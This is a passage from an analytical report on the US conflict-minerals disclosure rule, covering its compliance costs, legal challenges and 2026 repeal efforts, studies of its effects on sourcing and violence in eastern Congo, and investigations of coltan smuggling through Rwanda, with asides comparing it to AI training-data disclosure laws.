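| SEC's proposal | Compliance, without many of the affected suppliers | $71.2 million |
| NAM's forecast | Filers and suppliers, with much double counting, in Tulane's view | $9–16 billion |
| Tulane's forecast | The supply chain from mine to manufacturer | $7.93 billion |
| SEC's final rule, 2012 | Initial compliance | $3–4 billion |
| SEC's final rule, 2012 | Each later year | $207–609 million |
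| Tulane's survey, 2014 | Filers' own first-year spending | $709.8 million |

Companies therefore spent about ten times what the SEC first predicted, roughly a fifth of what it predicted in 2012, and an eleventh of what Tulane had predicted. Much of the gap with the 2012 forecast arose because the SEC expected its final rule to affect about 6,000 listed companies, and only 1,321 filed. If 6,000 had each spent Tulane's average, the total would have been $3.3 billion, within the SEC's range, though this match is probably luck given what Schwartz and Nelson found in the SEC's method.

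The total was also low because hardly any companies bought an audit. *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High*, a post on the corporate-law blog The Race to the Bottom, reproduces part of Tulane's breakdown. Companies spent $97.5 million on computer systems for tracing and reporting, but only $650,000 on independent audits, less than 0.1% of the total.

Fewer than one in ten filers responded to the survey, and companies with large bills and a grievance may have been more eager to answer. The survey also covers only the first year, when companies had to build systems they could reuse.

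#### Small firms and suppliers

Small companies paid less in dollars but far more relative to their size. Those with revenue under $100 million spent $190,333 on average, which would be about 0.4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million. The overall average of $545,962 would be about 0.005% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

Tulane's first-year total of $709.8 million leaves out the cost to private firms that had to answer the questionnaires, so the true cost was higher by an unknown amount. The rule doesn't apply to a family-owned maker of connectors, for example, but its listed customers still expect answers from it. One industry representative told GAO that a single company may work with about 1,000 suppliers across the tiers of its supply chain. Nobody paid these suppliers for the time they spent on the rule, and the survey of filers couldn't measure it.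 The shared template must have kept the cost down, since a supplier can fill it in once and send it to every customer.

### How the rule lost much of its force

The law Congress wrote required companies to list the products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free" (DRC is the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and to get an independent audit of their report (SEC, 2012), but most companies no longer do either.

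NAM and other business groups sued. In April 2014, weeks before the first filings were due, a federal appeals court ruled in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* that the government could not force companies to describe their products as not found to be "DRC conflict free". The majority thought this label went beyond fact because it made a company declare itself morally responsible for a war. The court reheard the question and reached the same conclusion in 2015. A dissenting judge thought the label was factual, since the law defined it and companies were free to explain it.

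The court left the rest of the rule in place, including the inquiry, the due diligence and the report. The ruling therefore offers limited help to xAI in its compelled-speech challenge to AB 2013, which requires a description of data but doesn't prescribe a label.

The SEC's staff responded in 2014 by telling companies that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free", which weakened the rule in practice. A company could avoid the cost of an audit by not using the label, even if its product qualified. GAO found that of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted an audit and 114 cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not doing so. No company in the sample of 100 used the label.

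In April 2017, after the courts had sent the rule back to the SEC, the agency's staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the due diligence requirement (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 2, 2025*). A company could then file the short form alone. The statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still bring a case.

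Most companies carried on as before. The number of filings fell by 156 in the three years up to 2017 and by 160 in the five years after, so the decline slowed. The share of companies that couldn't tell where their minerals came from didn't clearly rise either. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, suggests in *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* that companies stuck to a routine that worked and were unsure how to apply the statement. One industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting because they fear losing business. Of the companies that filed in 2023, 42 also reported on cobalt, which the rule doesn't cover.

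This is some of the better evidence that a disclosure duty can create habits and customer demands that outlast the threat of enforcement. It is weaker evidence that a law could work without enforcement from the start, because companies had already built their systems and trained their suppliers by 2017.

#### The attempt to end it in 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, with the support of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, introduced a bill in January 2026 to repeal what is left of the rule. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 30 votes to 24 a week later. According to *HR 7085* (2026) on WTFVote, a site that tracks legislation, the bill went onto the House calendar in March and had gone no further by mid-June.

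On 2 June, Huizenga and French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, also wrote to President Trump, asking him to terminate the disclosure duty, or at least to revise or waive it (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). They argued that the duty drives American firms out of central Africa and leaves the minerals to China, and they cited GAO's finding that the rule had not reduced violence in Congo.

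The letter says that companies "have spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours", which reads like a total for the life of the rule but matches Tulane's estimate for the first year alone. The letter also quotes the legal scholar Jeff Schwartz, of Schwartz and Nelson, who found that the filings contain too little information for the law to work. Schwartz blamed the law, the SEC's rules and the companies' own efforts, so his diagnosis could support a stricter rule as easily as repeal.

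The President can end the duty only by certifying to Congress that no armed groups are still directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. That would be hard to reconcile with the reports GAO cites of armed groups still profiting from the trade. A waiver is easier. If the President decides that one is needed for national security, the SEC must suspend or revise the requirements for up to two years. Trump's first administration drafted a memorandum to suspend the rule, but he never signed it.

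By early December 2026 he had announced neither a termination nor a waiver in response to the letter. The rule therefore remains in force, and so does the staff's 2017 promise not to enforce its due diligence provisions, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Companies still had to file this year, and some continue to file the full report. Xylem (2026), a water-technology company, attached one to the form it signed on 22 May.

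### Who checks the answers

The filings are good evidence of effort. They record how many companies sent questionnaires, how many suppliers replied and how many smelters had passed an audit. A decade of filings shows that companies know more about their suppliers than they did in 2014. Occasionally the filings also record a change in what a company buys. One company reported that it had removed every uncertified smelter from its supply chain, which is the kind of conduct the law was meant to produce.

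However, GAO counts what companies report and doesn't test whether it is true. Checking would require tracing ore back through smelters and traders to a mine, which the government has struggled to do too. The Department of Commerce, which had to list the world's processing facilities, said it could not determine whether the minerals those facilities handled had financed armed groups.

Even the audit that Congress wanted would not have established where a company's minerals came from. Under the SEC's rule, the auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its due diligence according to a recognised standard and accurately described what it did. A company could pass with tantalum from a militia's mine, as long as it had asked the right questions and accurately reported the answers.

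## Statistical studies of sourcing, violence and welfare after the rule

Filings alone can't show whether the rule changed how companies buy or made people near mines safer, so researchers have combined thousands of filings with records of web traffic, company revenues and armed clashes. They have fairly good evidence that buyers changed, but they can tie only a small part of that change to disclosure. Their results on violence seem to conflict, with one team reporting a fall of about a third and others reporting increases.

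### Buyers and smelters

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, collected the smelter lists in companies' filings from 2014 to 2018. The average share of certified smelters on these lists rose every year, from 44.6% to 81.9%.

Some of that large increase may not reflect a change in where companies got their metal. Fewer than half of the companies named their smelters, and a company with an embarrassing list could leave it out. The 2014 average comes from 147 companies and the 2018 average from 316, so the two figures partly describe different companies. The share could also have risen without any company changing suppliers, as smelters already on the lists passed the audit. The number of certified smelters in the data grew from 64 in 2014 to 195 in 2017. If smelters sought the audit because their customers kept asking about it,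 that is still a change in conduct, but further up the supply chain.

To find out whether buyers prefer certified smelters, Baik and colleagues counted how many companies listed each of 301 smelters each year. In 2018 the average certified smelter appeared on about 436 lists, compared with about 335 for the average uncertified smelter. This gap probably overstates the value of a certificate, since a big smelter with many customers has more reason to get one. So they compared each smelter's listings before and after certification, and removed any change shared by other smelters in the same country that year. By this comparison, a smelter gained about 23 listings when it became certified, or roughly 9% of the average smelter's total.

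The average company listed 170 smelters, some of which may have supplied none of its metal. The lists also don't include quantities, so a company that bought a tonne of tin from a smelter and one that bought a gram would each list it once.

#### Does being read make a difference?

Baik and colleagues tested the reputational argument for disclosure using the SEC's website logs, which show how often people downloaded each company's filing. They excluded automated downloads and compared the remaining downloads of each filing with the company's sourcing two years later, because a company that attracts attention in 2014 can change its suppliers in 2015 and will report the change in 2016.

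Each additional 100 downloads was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher certified share. Companies with more downloads were also more likely to report a policy of dropping smelters that refused to improve. The share of companies with such a policy rose from 45.1% to 64.3% between 2015 and 2017.

The effect of downloads is statistically significant but small. A quarter of filings had 33 downloads or fewer in a year, and a quarter had 88 or more. That difference of 55 downloads corresponds to less than one percentage point in the share of smelters that were certified, while the average share rose by 37 points over the period. Most of the rise must have another explanation, such as the spread of audits or pressure from large customers.

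It is also unclear whether the attention caused the change. The researchers adjusted for each company's size, profits, debt and industry, but they still compared one company with another. A company with a famous brand may attract more readers and have a better sourcing department, and it would have had both without the rule.

Certification at least gave buyers an easy way to act on what they learned, because they could check a name against a list. Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 creates such a list for datasets. The minerals rule didn't create one either, but it gave companies a reason to use the list that industry had created.

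### Customers and investors

Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, examined whether the market reacts to these filings, which matters if companies clean up their supply chains because they fear that reaction. Maciá gathered all the filings from 2014 to 2016 and sorted them by how risky they would look to an ordinary reader. In "conflict-free" filings, companies gave no reason to suspect minerals from the region, or traced them to certified sources. In "DRC conflict" filings, companies said that some minerals may have come from the region and that they couldn't verify that these were clean. The rest were "undeterminable". Maciá then compared these categories with the companies' revenues and share prices.

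Companies whose filings implied a higher risk of funding the conflict had higher revenues and better stock performance than those whose filings implied a lower risk. The revenue result is less certain, because the article's introduction also describes an effect on revenues as not statistically significant. Even without that result, Maciá found no sign of the market discipline that Congress was counting on. The number of companies reporting a higher risk rose over the three years.

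Maciá attributes this to readers treating the filing as evidence about the company's honesty. Globalstar, a satellite company, heard back from 63 of its 66 suppliers, and 32 of those said they didn't know where their minerals came from. With answers like these, a company that claims to be certain its products are clean may seem less trustworthy than one that admits a problem. That is possible, but the reason may instead be that successful companies have more products, more suppliers and better tracing, and so find more to report.

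The result was different for a smaller group of companies in the industries most exposed to conflict minerals. The Responsible Sourcing Network, a non-profit, scored these companies on their due diligence and their commitments to improve, and those with better scores had higher revenues in later quarters. Maciá suggests that consumers can use a specialist's score more easily than a securities filing. Alternatively, companies with growing sales may be able to afford better compliance staff.

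Maciá's findings are compatible with those of Baik and colleagues. A manager may fear a campaign or a bad headline and switch smelters even though customers would not have noticed. The number of companies reporting a risk can also rise while sourcing improves, because a company that traces its minerals for the first time may discover that some came from Congo. Together, the two studies don't support the simple version of the theory, in which shoppers read about a supply chain and buy another brand.

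### Studies that date the effect from 2010

Most of the research on violence uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places subject to a rule with the change in other places. Suppose clashes rise by ten a year in the mining territories that a law targets and by four in other territories. The law's estimated effect is the difference of six, assuming both groups would have seen the same change without it.

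The main studies take their counts of violence from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a database that a non-profit compiles from news reports, charities and local observers. Several also use maps of artisanal (hand-dug) mines from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute.

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, treated the policy as starting in July 2010, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and followed events until the end of 2012. They compared territories (in effect, administrative districts) in eastern Congo that the policy targeted with untargeted ones. The targeted territories were those under the Congolese government's temporary mining ban of 2010 and those with mines on a US State Department map of conflict areas. According to GAO's summary, the law made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians.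 Parker and Vadheim suggest that groups pushed out of the minerals trade looted to replace the lost income.

Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) used the same kind of comparison in *More Legislation, More Violence?*. According to GAO, they found that fighting, looting and attacks on civilians all increased in territories with an average number of gold mines.

*Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) also measures effects from July 2010, but compares the ten countries the law covers (Congo and its neighbours) with countries it doesn't cover. GAO reports that the study found the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016. The study counted riots and protests as conflict, as well as battles and attacks on civilians.

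#### Jobs and infant deaths

Bloem also found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the 3T mines that the institute's teams visited between 2009 and 2017. Losing that work harmed the workers, and Bloem thinks it may also explain some of the violence, because men who can no longer earn a living by mining have more reason to join an armed group.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the targeted 3T mines with those in other villages, before and after the law. They found that the risk of an infant dying near the mines more than doubled. They suggest that families bought less health care for mothers and babies.

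These are the most serious harms attributed to the law, but each has far less research behind it than the findings on violence. Both studies also measure the combined effects of the law, the mining ban and the electronics companies' boycott. If the ban and boycott would have happened without the law, disclosure is responsible for less of the damage.

### A fall of about a third

Baik and colleagues start the treatment period later, after the first filings in 2014, and cover almost all of Africa. They divide it into about 10,000 squares of 55 by 55 kilometres and follow them from 2010 to 2019, which gives 103,240 observations, one per square per year. A square counts as a mining region if it or a neighbouring square has an industrial mine. They then make three comparisons, together called a triple difference. The invented figures below are the percentage of squares with at least one conflict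 in a year.

| Squares | Before 2015 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered countries, mining regions | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Covered countries, elsewhere | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Other countries, mining regions | 15% | 18% | +3 |
| Other countries, elsewhere | 10% | 12% | +2 |

1. Take the change over time in each row. This removes anything permanent about a place, such as its terrain.
2. Within the covered countries, subtract the change elsewhere from the change in mining regions: 2 − 6 = −4. This removes anything that affected the whole country, such as an election.
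3. Do the same in the other countries: 3 − 2 = +1. This is what happened to mining regions where the law did not apply.
4. Subtract the second result from the first: −4 − 1 = −5. The law gets the credit for a fall of five percentage points.

In the real data, the probability of at least one conflict fell by 3.3 percentage points on this measure, and the number of conflicts fell by 34.6%. The whole effect came from non-democracies. Conflict in mining regions also became less sensitive to mineral prices, which would make sense if armed groups profited less from price rises than before.

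In the invented example, conflict in the covered mining regions went up from 20% to 22%, yet the method still produces an estimated fall. Something similar may have happened in Africa. Baik and colleagues say in a footnote that conflicts in the covered mining regions may have stayed about the same, and they advise caution. So the estimate of about 35% means that these regions had less conflict than the comparison predicts they would have had without the law, not that a third of the violence stopped.

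#### The same method closer to the mines

Baik and colleagues then repeated the analysis for artisanal mines in eastern Congo, which are much closer to what Congress had in mind. They compared 27 territories on the State Department's map with other eastern territories, month by month, again with 2014 as the turning point. They report that the probability of conflict fell by 22.8% in a territory on the map with an average number of 3T mines, and rose by about 17% in one with an average number of gold mines. They call the evidence on gold weak in their introduction, although the estimate is statistically significant at the strictest of the usual levels.

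Those percentages leave out part of the result. The model has three relevant terms:

- being in a treated territory after 2014: +10.7 percentage points
- each 3T mine in a treated territory: −0.3 points
- each gold mine in a treated territory: +0.1 points

Treated territories with any 3T mines had 27.3 of them on average, which lowers the probability of conflict by 8.2 points, the 22.8% fall. But the first term adds 10.7 points for every treated territory, so the probability rises by a net 2.5 points compared with untreated territories. A treated territory would need about 36 3T mines and no gold mines for the two effects to cancel out. These figures are approximate because the inputs are rounded. The study's results for eastern Congo suggest that tin, tantalum and tungsten mines offset part of an increase in conflict, not that violence around them fell by a quarter.

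### GAO's estimates

GAO ran its own analysis for its October 2024 final report on the rule. It followed 90 territories and cities in eastern Congo each month from July 2004 to December 2022 and set the start of the treatment at July 2010. Like Parker and Vadheim, it compared the territories that the policy probably affected most with the rest. It adjusted for rainfall, violence in neighbouring territories, and mineral prices combined with the number of mines in each territory. This last adjustment matters because a rise in the gold price could draw armed groups to gold mines even without the American law.

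GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. Its main estimate for a treated territory without mines was an increase of 6.1 percentage points in the chance of a violent event in a given month. The margin of error runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of 13, so the increase could be due to chance, but a large fall is unlikely.

The result for gold is clearer. In treated territories with an average number of gold mines (about 75), the probability of a violent event rose by a further 69% (margin of error 43% to 95%). The increase for battles alone was 102%. GAO calls this a "spread" of violence because the measure is whether a territory had any violent event in a month, not how many it had, so a rise from one attack a month to twenty would not show up.

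When GAO divided the territories into four groups by number of gold mines, only the group with the most mines showed a significant increase. This makes the finding less robust than the average suggests, because if a few gold-rich territories account for most of the effect, a local war there could also explain it.

For 3T mines, GAO found no effect in its main model. In the version with four groups, it found less violence in the treated territories with the fewest and the most 3T mines. One sentence in the report's appendix calls these results increases, but the table and a footnote both show decreases. The decreases give some support to the view of Baik and colleagues that the law helped around 3T mines, but they are not consistent enough to settle the question.

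#### The neighbouring countries

GAO used a different method, synthetic control, for eight of Congo's neighbours. It compared each neighbour with a blend of other poor countries, weighted to match the neighbour's violence, income, ethnic diversity and dependence on natural resources before the law. If the law had an effect, the neighbour and the blend should have diverged after July 2010.

Some neighbouring countries diverged from their twins in levels of violence, but so did many countries that the law doesn't cover. The Central African Republic diverged most among the neighbours, but eight countries outside the region diverged further. GAO therefore concluded that the law probably had no effect on violence in the neighbouring countries. The main analysis stops in August 2015, little more than a year after the first filings, but an extension to 2022 gave a similar result. The analysis measures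 violence across whole countries, so it could miss an improvement confined to mining areas.

### The SEC's objections

The SEC's staff objected strongly to a draft of GAO's report. GAO printed their letter with its replies, and the exchange is a good guide to weak points across this field.

The SEC staff first objected that disclosure could not have caused violence in 2011, because the SEC adopted the rule in August 2012 and received the first filings in 2014. GAO replied with the deterrence argument, that companies and governments began to act as soon as Congress passed the law. Some companies were mapping their suppliers before the SEC had finished writing the rule. The SEC's objection still matters for measuring the effect of disclosure, because a study that starts in 2010 can't separate the effect of published filings from the effect of frightened companies leaving the region.

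The staff also said that other events could explain the results. The armed group M23 rebelled in 2012 and 2013 around the city of Goma, and again from 2021. Violence in parts of the east rose sharply from 2017. The method accounts for events that affect every territory equally, but these did not. GAO answered that the gold result holds when the data stop in 2016, and that other researchers found it using different periods. Stopping the data in 2016 answers the objection about 2017, but it doesn't address the first M23 rebellion, which falls after July 2010 and before 2016. GAO also counted the mining ban and the boycott as part of the law's effect because it saw them as responses to the law. This assumes that neither would have happened without the law.

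The comparison group was another problem because the law applied to all of eastern Congo, leaving no unaffected area to compare with. GAO said it was comparing places the law affected more with places it affected less. If armed groups carried the violence into the less affected places, the true harm would be greater than the estimate. The SEC's staff pointed out that the law might instead have calmed those places, in which case the estimate would overstate the harm. The data can't rule out either possibility.

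An increase in recorded violence could reflect more reporting rather than more violence. The Kivu Security Tracker, a new local monitoring project, supplied 6% of ACLED's violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% in 2018. When GAO removed the events that only the tracker had reported, the gold result barely changed. GAO also cited research that compared ACLED with villagers' memories and found that the database missed events in 2010 and 2011. This suggests that ACLED undercounted violence just after the law, but the evidence covers only two years.

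Finally, the staff complained that the draft left out the 35% fall that Baik and colleagues had found. GAO said it had excluded the estimate because it combines Congo with its neighbours and uses no data from before the law. The main analysis does lack data from before the law, but Baik and colleagues also ran a check with data from 2007, which supported their assumption that the two groups of mining regions had followed similar trends.

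GAO's draft implied that the rule had caused violence to spread. GAO softened this in the final report, writing mostly that the rule "was associated with" a spread of violence.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Treatment starts | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | July 2010 | Targeted and other territories, eastern Congo | 2004–2012 | More looting and attacks on civilians |
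| Stoop and colleagues | 2010 | Targeted and other territories, eastern Congo | From 2004 | More violence where there is gold |
| Bloem | July 2010 | Covered and other countries | 2004–2016 | Conflict in Congo roughly doubled |
| GAO, eastern Congo | July 2010 | Targeted and other territories | 2004–2022 | No fall; violence spread around gold mines |
| Baik and colleagues, Africa | After 2014 | Mining and other regions, covered and other countries | 2010–2019 | About 35% fewer conflicts, relative to other regions |
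| Baik and colleagues, eastern Congo | After 2014 | Targeted and other territories | 2010–2019 | Better around 3T mines, worse around gold |

The choice of start date alone could produce opposite findings from the same data. Suppose violence stood at 100 before the law, jumped to 150 from 2011 to 2014, and settled at 120 from 2015 to 2019. A researcher who dates the treatment from the law's passage in 2010 compares 100 with an average of 133 and finds that the law increased violence by a third. One who dates it from the first filings compares 150 with 120 and finds that violence fell by 20%. Both would be right, because passing the law would have done harm and the years of disclosure would have undone some of it.

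There is little evidence for this way of reconciling the studies. If violence had jumped after 2010, Baik and colleagues should have seen it rise in the covered mining regions relative to the others before 2014, but they found no significant difference between the two in those years.

The M23 rebellion of 2012 and 2013 also complicates the comparison. In studies that measure effects from 2010, the rebellion comes after the treatment and makes the law look harmful. In studies that measure effects after 2014, it falls in the "before" period, so the calm that followed can make the filings look helpful. The two groups of studies could therefore reach opposite results even if disclosure had no effect.

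The difference in results probably comes more from the choice of mines than from the choice of dates. The Africa-wide estimate uses industrial mines, and its data don't cleanly separate the four minerals from others. Armed groups interfere less with industrial mines because mining companies pay for guards and have the support of the army and mining police. A fall in violence there might reflect better security or new investment. When Baik and colleagues kept their 2014 date but switched to artisanal mines in eastern Congo, the overall improvement disappeared and the pattern was much closer to GAO's. The switch also changed the comparison group, so the test is imperfect, but it shows that using a later start date is not enough to find a fall in violence.

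The territory-level studies are the better guide to whether the rule would bring peace to eastern Congo, which was the question Congress asked. None of them shows an overall fall in violence, but they don't prove that the law made the region as a whole more violent either. GAO's estimate of the general effect is too uncertain to show that, and Bloem's much larger estimate includes riots and protests. Experts told GAO that they wouldn't have expected a disclosure rule alone to end the fighting, since armed groups also get money from roadblocks, kidnapping, timber and taxes on crops.

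### From tin to gold

The most robust finding is that violence shifted towards gold. It appears whether researchers measure from 2010 or 2014. GAO still finds it without the Kivu tracker, without the years after 2016, and with only the mines that researchers had visited before 2011. The finding disappears in one alternative model, a simple regression on the number of violent events. The studies are also less independent than they look, because they share the ACLED data and mostly compare the same territories.

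Armed groups may have shifted to fighting for gold mines because tin, tantalum and tungsten had become harder to sell. Those three minerals leave the mine mixed with rock that can help to identify where they came from, and American companies buy products that contain them. Gold is easy to separate from the rock, melt and smuggle, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, who don't file reports with the SEC.

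Field reports describe a similar difference between gold and 3T mines. The State Department reported in a 2017 cable that tracing schemes had reduced armed groups' presence around 3T mines but that conflict around gold mines had not fallen. Between 2021 and 2023, the International Peace Information Service visited 829 mines and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the 3T sites. The survey can't show what caused the gap, and interference was still common at the 3T sites.

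A disclosure duty for AI could likewise push developers towards the sources that are hardest to trace. To avoid awkward questions about a site, a developer could stop crawling it and buy the same pages from a broker, whom the EU form often doesn't require it to name. The developer could then leave the site off its published list of domains, but the people who wrote the pages would be no better off.

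## Field investigations of false tags, smuggling and buyers' withdrawal

Investigators have visited mining towns, interviewed smugglers and compared customs records to learn how ore from a militia's mine gets clean papers, which statistics can't show. They have strong evidence that traders falsify certificates of origin, and they can describe how, but they know much less about what share of the trade is falsely certified. Reporters and investigators have also recorded buyers leaving the region altogether, which hurts honest miners too.

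### How a bag of ore gets its papers

Most of the recent evidence concerns coltan, the ore of tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors of phones, laptops and cars. The International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI) has for years been the main scheme for tracing 3T ores in the region. The tin industry's association set it up in 2009 and the tantalum industry's association joined later, according to *The ITSCI laundromat*, a 2022 report by the campaign group Global Witness. The table traces ore exported through Rwanda.

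| Stage | What should happen | How a false entry can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Officials seal each bag of ore with a numbered tag and log it | Someone puts a genuine tag on a bag from another mine, or a mine reports more ore than it dug |
| Exporter | It gathers tagged bags in Kigali, the capital, and a laboratory measures the ore's grade | It mixes smuggled ore with local ore |
| International trader | It ships the ore from an East African port and passes on the papers | Exporter and trader have the same owners, which makes the original seller harder to find |
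| Smelter | It checks the papers, mixes ore from several places and extracts the metal, and an auditor reviews its checks | The auditor accepts papers that were false from the start |
| Electronics company | It asks suppliers which smelters they use and reports the names | It relies on the smelter's audit |

A tag identifies a bag of ore, but it shows which mine the ore came from only if the person who attached it was honest. A laboratory can check the ore's origin only before smelting, because the smelted metal no longer carries the signature of any one mine. Germany spent millions of dollars developing a test that works out where ore came from by its chemical make-up. Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test and questions its reliability, according to an expert cited in Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026).

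Training a base model, like smelting ore, obscures where the inputs came from, since nobody can read a list of sources off the finished weights. But training doesn't use up the data, so an AI developer can keep a copy of everything it trained on and show it to an inspector. The inspector would still depend on whoever first recorded where each item came from.

### ITSCI's dispute with its critics

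For the 2022 report, Global Witness did field research in more than ten mining areas of eastern Congo, interviewed over 90 people and reviewed dozens of videos that local researchers recorded. It concluded that traders were using ITSCI to launder large amounts of smuggled ore, some of it connected to armed groups or child labour, and that big Rwandan exporters had done this since the scheme began.

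ITSCI rejected this entirely. It said in Mining Weekly's *ITSCI says Global Witness report lacks balance, evidence* that it had recorded 1,300 incidents in 2021 alone and encouraged their resolution. Global Witness replied in *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) that ITSCI had failed to contest the allegations.

The 1,300 incidents show that ITSCI's staff look for problems and find them, but not whether they catch nearly all false tags or a tenth of them.

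ITSCI also said in GTR's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns* that it "does not claim to provide assurance or certification", and that the international guidance it follows doesn't require guarantees of conflict-free minerals. That guidance comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and asks companies to manage risks. The defence is fair, but a company that treats the tags as proof that its minerals are conflict-free is relying on a guarantee that ITSCI says it doesn't give.

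### Rubaya since April 2024

The mines around Rubaya, a town in North Kivu, supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. The armed group M23 captured them in April 2024. UN experts say Rwanda's army backs M23, which Rwanda denies (Barton, *Coltan from DRC conflict used in technology from major telecom firms*).

The UN Group of Experts, which investigates the conflict for the Security Council, estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and October 2024. It also estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month from taxing production and trade in Rubaya. Swissinfo's *Critical Minerals Driving Renewable Energy Growth* reports that by July 2025 the experts were calling the smuggling from eastern Congo into Rwanda "unprecedented".

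Global Witness then spent a year investigating who buys this coltan. Its researchers interviewed over 70 people and analysed customs records from January 2023 to September 2025. They estimated that more than 2,000 tonnes of conflict coltan had been smuggled. The UN's figure of 120 tonnes a month would give a total of 2,040 tonnes by the end of September 2025.

#### What the smugglers described

Four traders told Global Witness that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya received ITSCI tags. One said that the exporter brings the tags to the ore, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he phones the Rwandan mining authorities, who bring as many tags as he needs. A third said he collects his in Kibumba, a Congolese border town. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although a government official is supposed to do this.

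Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan, and Global Witness has evidence, stronger for some than for others, that at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. Four traders and an employee said that one exporter, Kanzamin, buys ore from Rubaya, and the employee added that Kanzamin had set up a small laboratory there to test it. A researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya approached another exporter, Sunrise Metal Company, which offered to buy the coltan and help get it across the border. The offer shows that Sunrise was willing to buy smuggled ore, but not that it had done so before.

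Other signs came from the paperwork. A laboratory certificate recorded a tantalum grade above 41%, much higher than is typical of Rwandan ore. ITSCI admitted the exporter Space Mining in 2024 even though, by its own assessment, three of the company's four suppliers were providing far more ore than they had recorded producing.

ITSCI has suspended or expelled six coltan exporters since 2024, though it soon readmitted two of them. Suspension doesn't always stop the trade. Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025, just as a new company at the same address began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers. Another exporter, Philbert Trading Minerals, started working with a rival tracing scheme, Better Mining, the same month ITSCI suspended it. Better Mining denies tagging any conflict coltan and says Global Witness has not shown otherwise.

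#### Why the audits missed it

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. All eight passed assessments in 2024 and 2025 under the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process (RMAP), the industry audit behind the list of certified smelters. According to Global Witness, at least four had probably processed coltan from Rubaya.

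Auditors are supposed to check whether a mine could have produced the amount a smelter bought in its name, but they usually don't know how much other smelters bought in the same mine's name. Suppose a mine can produce 10 tonnes a year, and traders sell 10 tonnes in its name to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees a plausible 10 tonnes, although at least 20 of the 30 came from somewhere else.

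The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which runs the audits, called the criticism unfounded. It said that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so auditors may not review a shipment from 2024 until 2026, and that many of the data points predate the escalation in fighting. The delay could explain why auditors missed particular shipments, but it doesn't explain how any single auditor could notice that a mine had sold its output three times.

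### How much of the trade is false

Rwanda's official exports of coltan have grown quickly:

| Year | Exports (tonnes) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,046 | – |
| 2022 | 1,305 | +259 |
| 2023 | 2,070 | +766 |
| 2024 | 2,384 | +314 |
| 2025 | 2,743 | +359 |

Global Witness attributes the growth in exports to smuggling, and UN experts have long said that Rwanda exports more than it mines. But the largest increase came in 2023, before M23 held the Rubaya mines. Other armed groups were already raiding the mines that year, so some of the extra ore may still have funded fighting. The export figures can't show how much of the growth was due to M23.

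ITSCI uses similar figures to question the UN's estimate. At 120 tonnes a month, smugglers would have brought in 960 tonnes between May and December 2024, yet the tantalum ore that ITSCI tagged in Rwanda rose by only about 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness answers that smuggled ore was already part of the 2023 total. It also thinks some coltan left Rwanda untagged, because other countries recorded importing over 2,900 tonnes from Rwanda in 2024, at least 500 more than Rwanda recorded exporting. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, so this gap is only weak evidence that coltan left untagged.

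The share of false tags therefore depends heavily on assumptions. If all 960 tonnes left through official channels, they made up 40% of Rwanda's exports in 2024, and if only half did, the share was 20%. Including ore that armed groups controlled before May would raise the share.

Interviews can't narrow this range. Global Witness looked for people who smuggle, so its witnesses aren't representative of all traders, and an exporter known to have bought ore from Rubaya could have got 5% of its cargo there or 95%. A better estimate would need output figures for each Rwandan mine. The government doesn't publish them, and ITSCI declined to share its own data, citing confidentiality.

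The evidence that falsification happens doesn't have this weakness. The witnesses are anonymous and admit to smuggling, but several independently named the same buyers, and their accounts are consistent with what UN experts found and with ITSCI's own incident reports.

### From the smelter to the phone

Global Witness says conflict coltan may have reached Amazon, Apple, Ericsson, LG Display, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sony, Toyota and Vodafone. It linked most of them to Rubaya through their own disclosures, which name the smelters in their supply chains, including some that had probably bought Rubaya coltan. This doesn't prove that any particular phone contains Rubaya coltan, because companies' smelter lists are often too broad.

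| Who | Role | Reply to Global Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's mining board | Oversees tagging | None |
| Traxys | Trader, Luxembourg | Its coltan came from identified Rwandan mines; it stopped buying tantalum from Rwanda in May 2025 |
| Halcyon | Trader, United Arab Emirates | It bought from Kanzamin, but there is no transaction-level evidence that the ore came from Rubaya |
| Ulba | Smelter, Kazakhstan | Denies any link to conflict; it stopped buying from the region in May 2024 |
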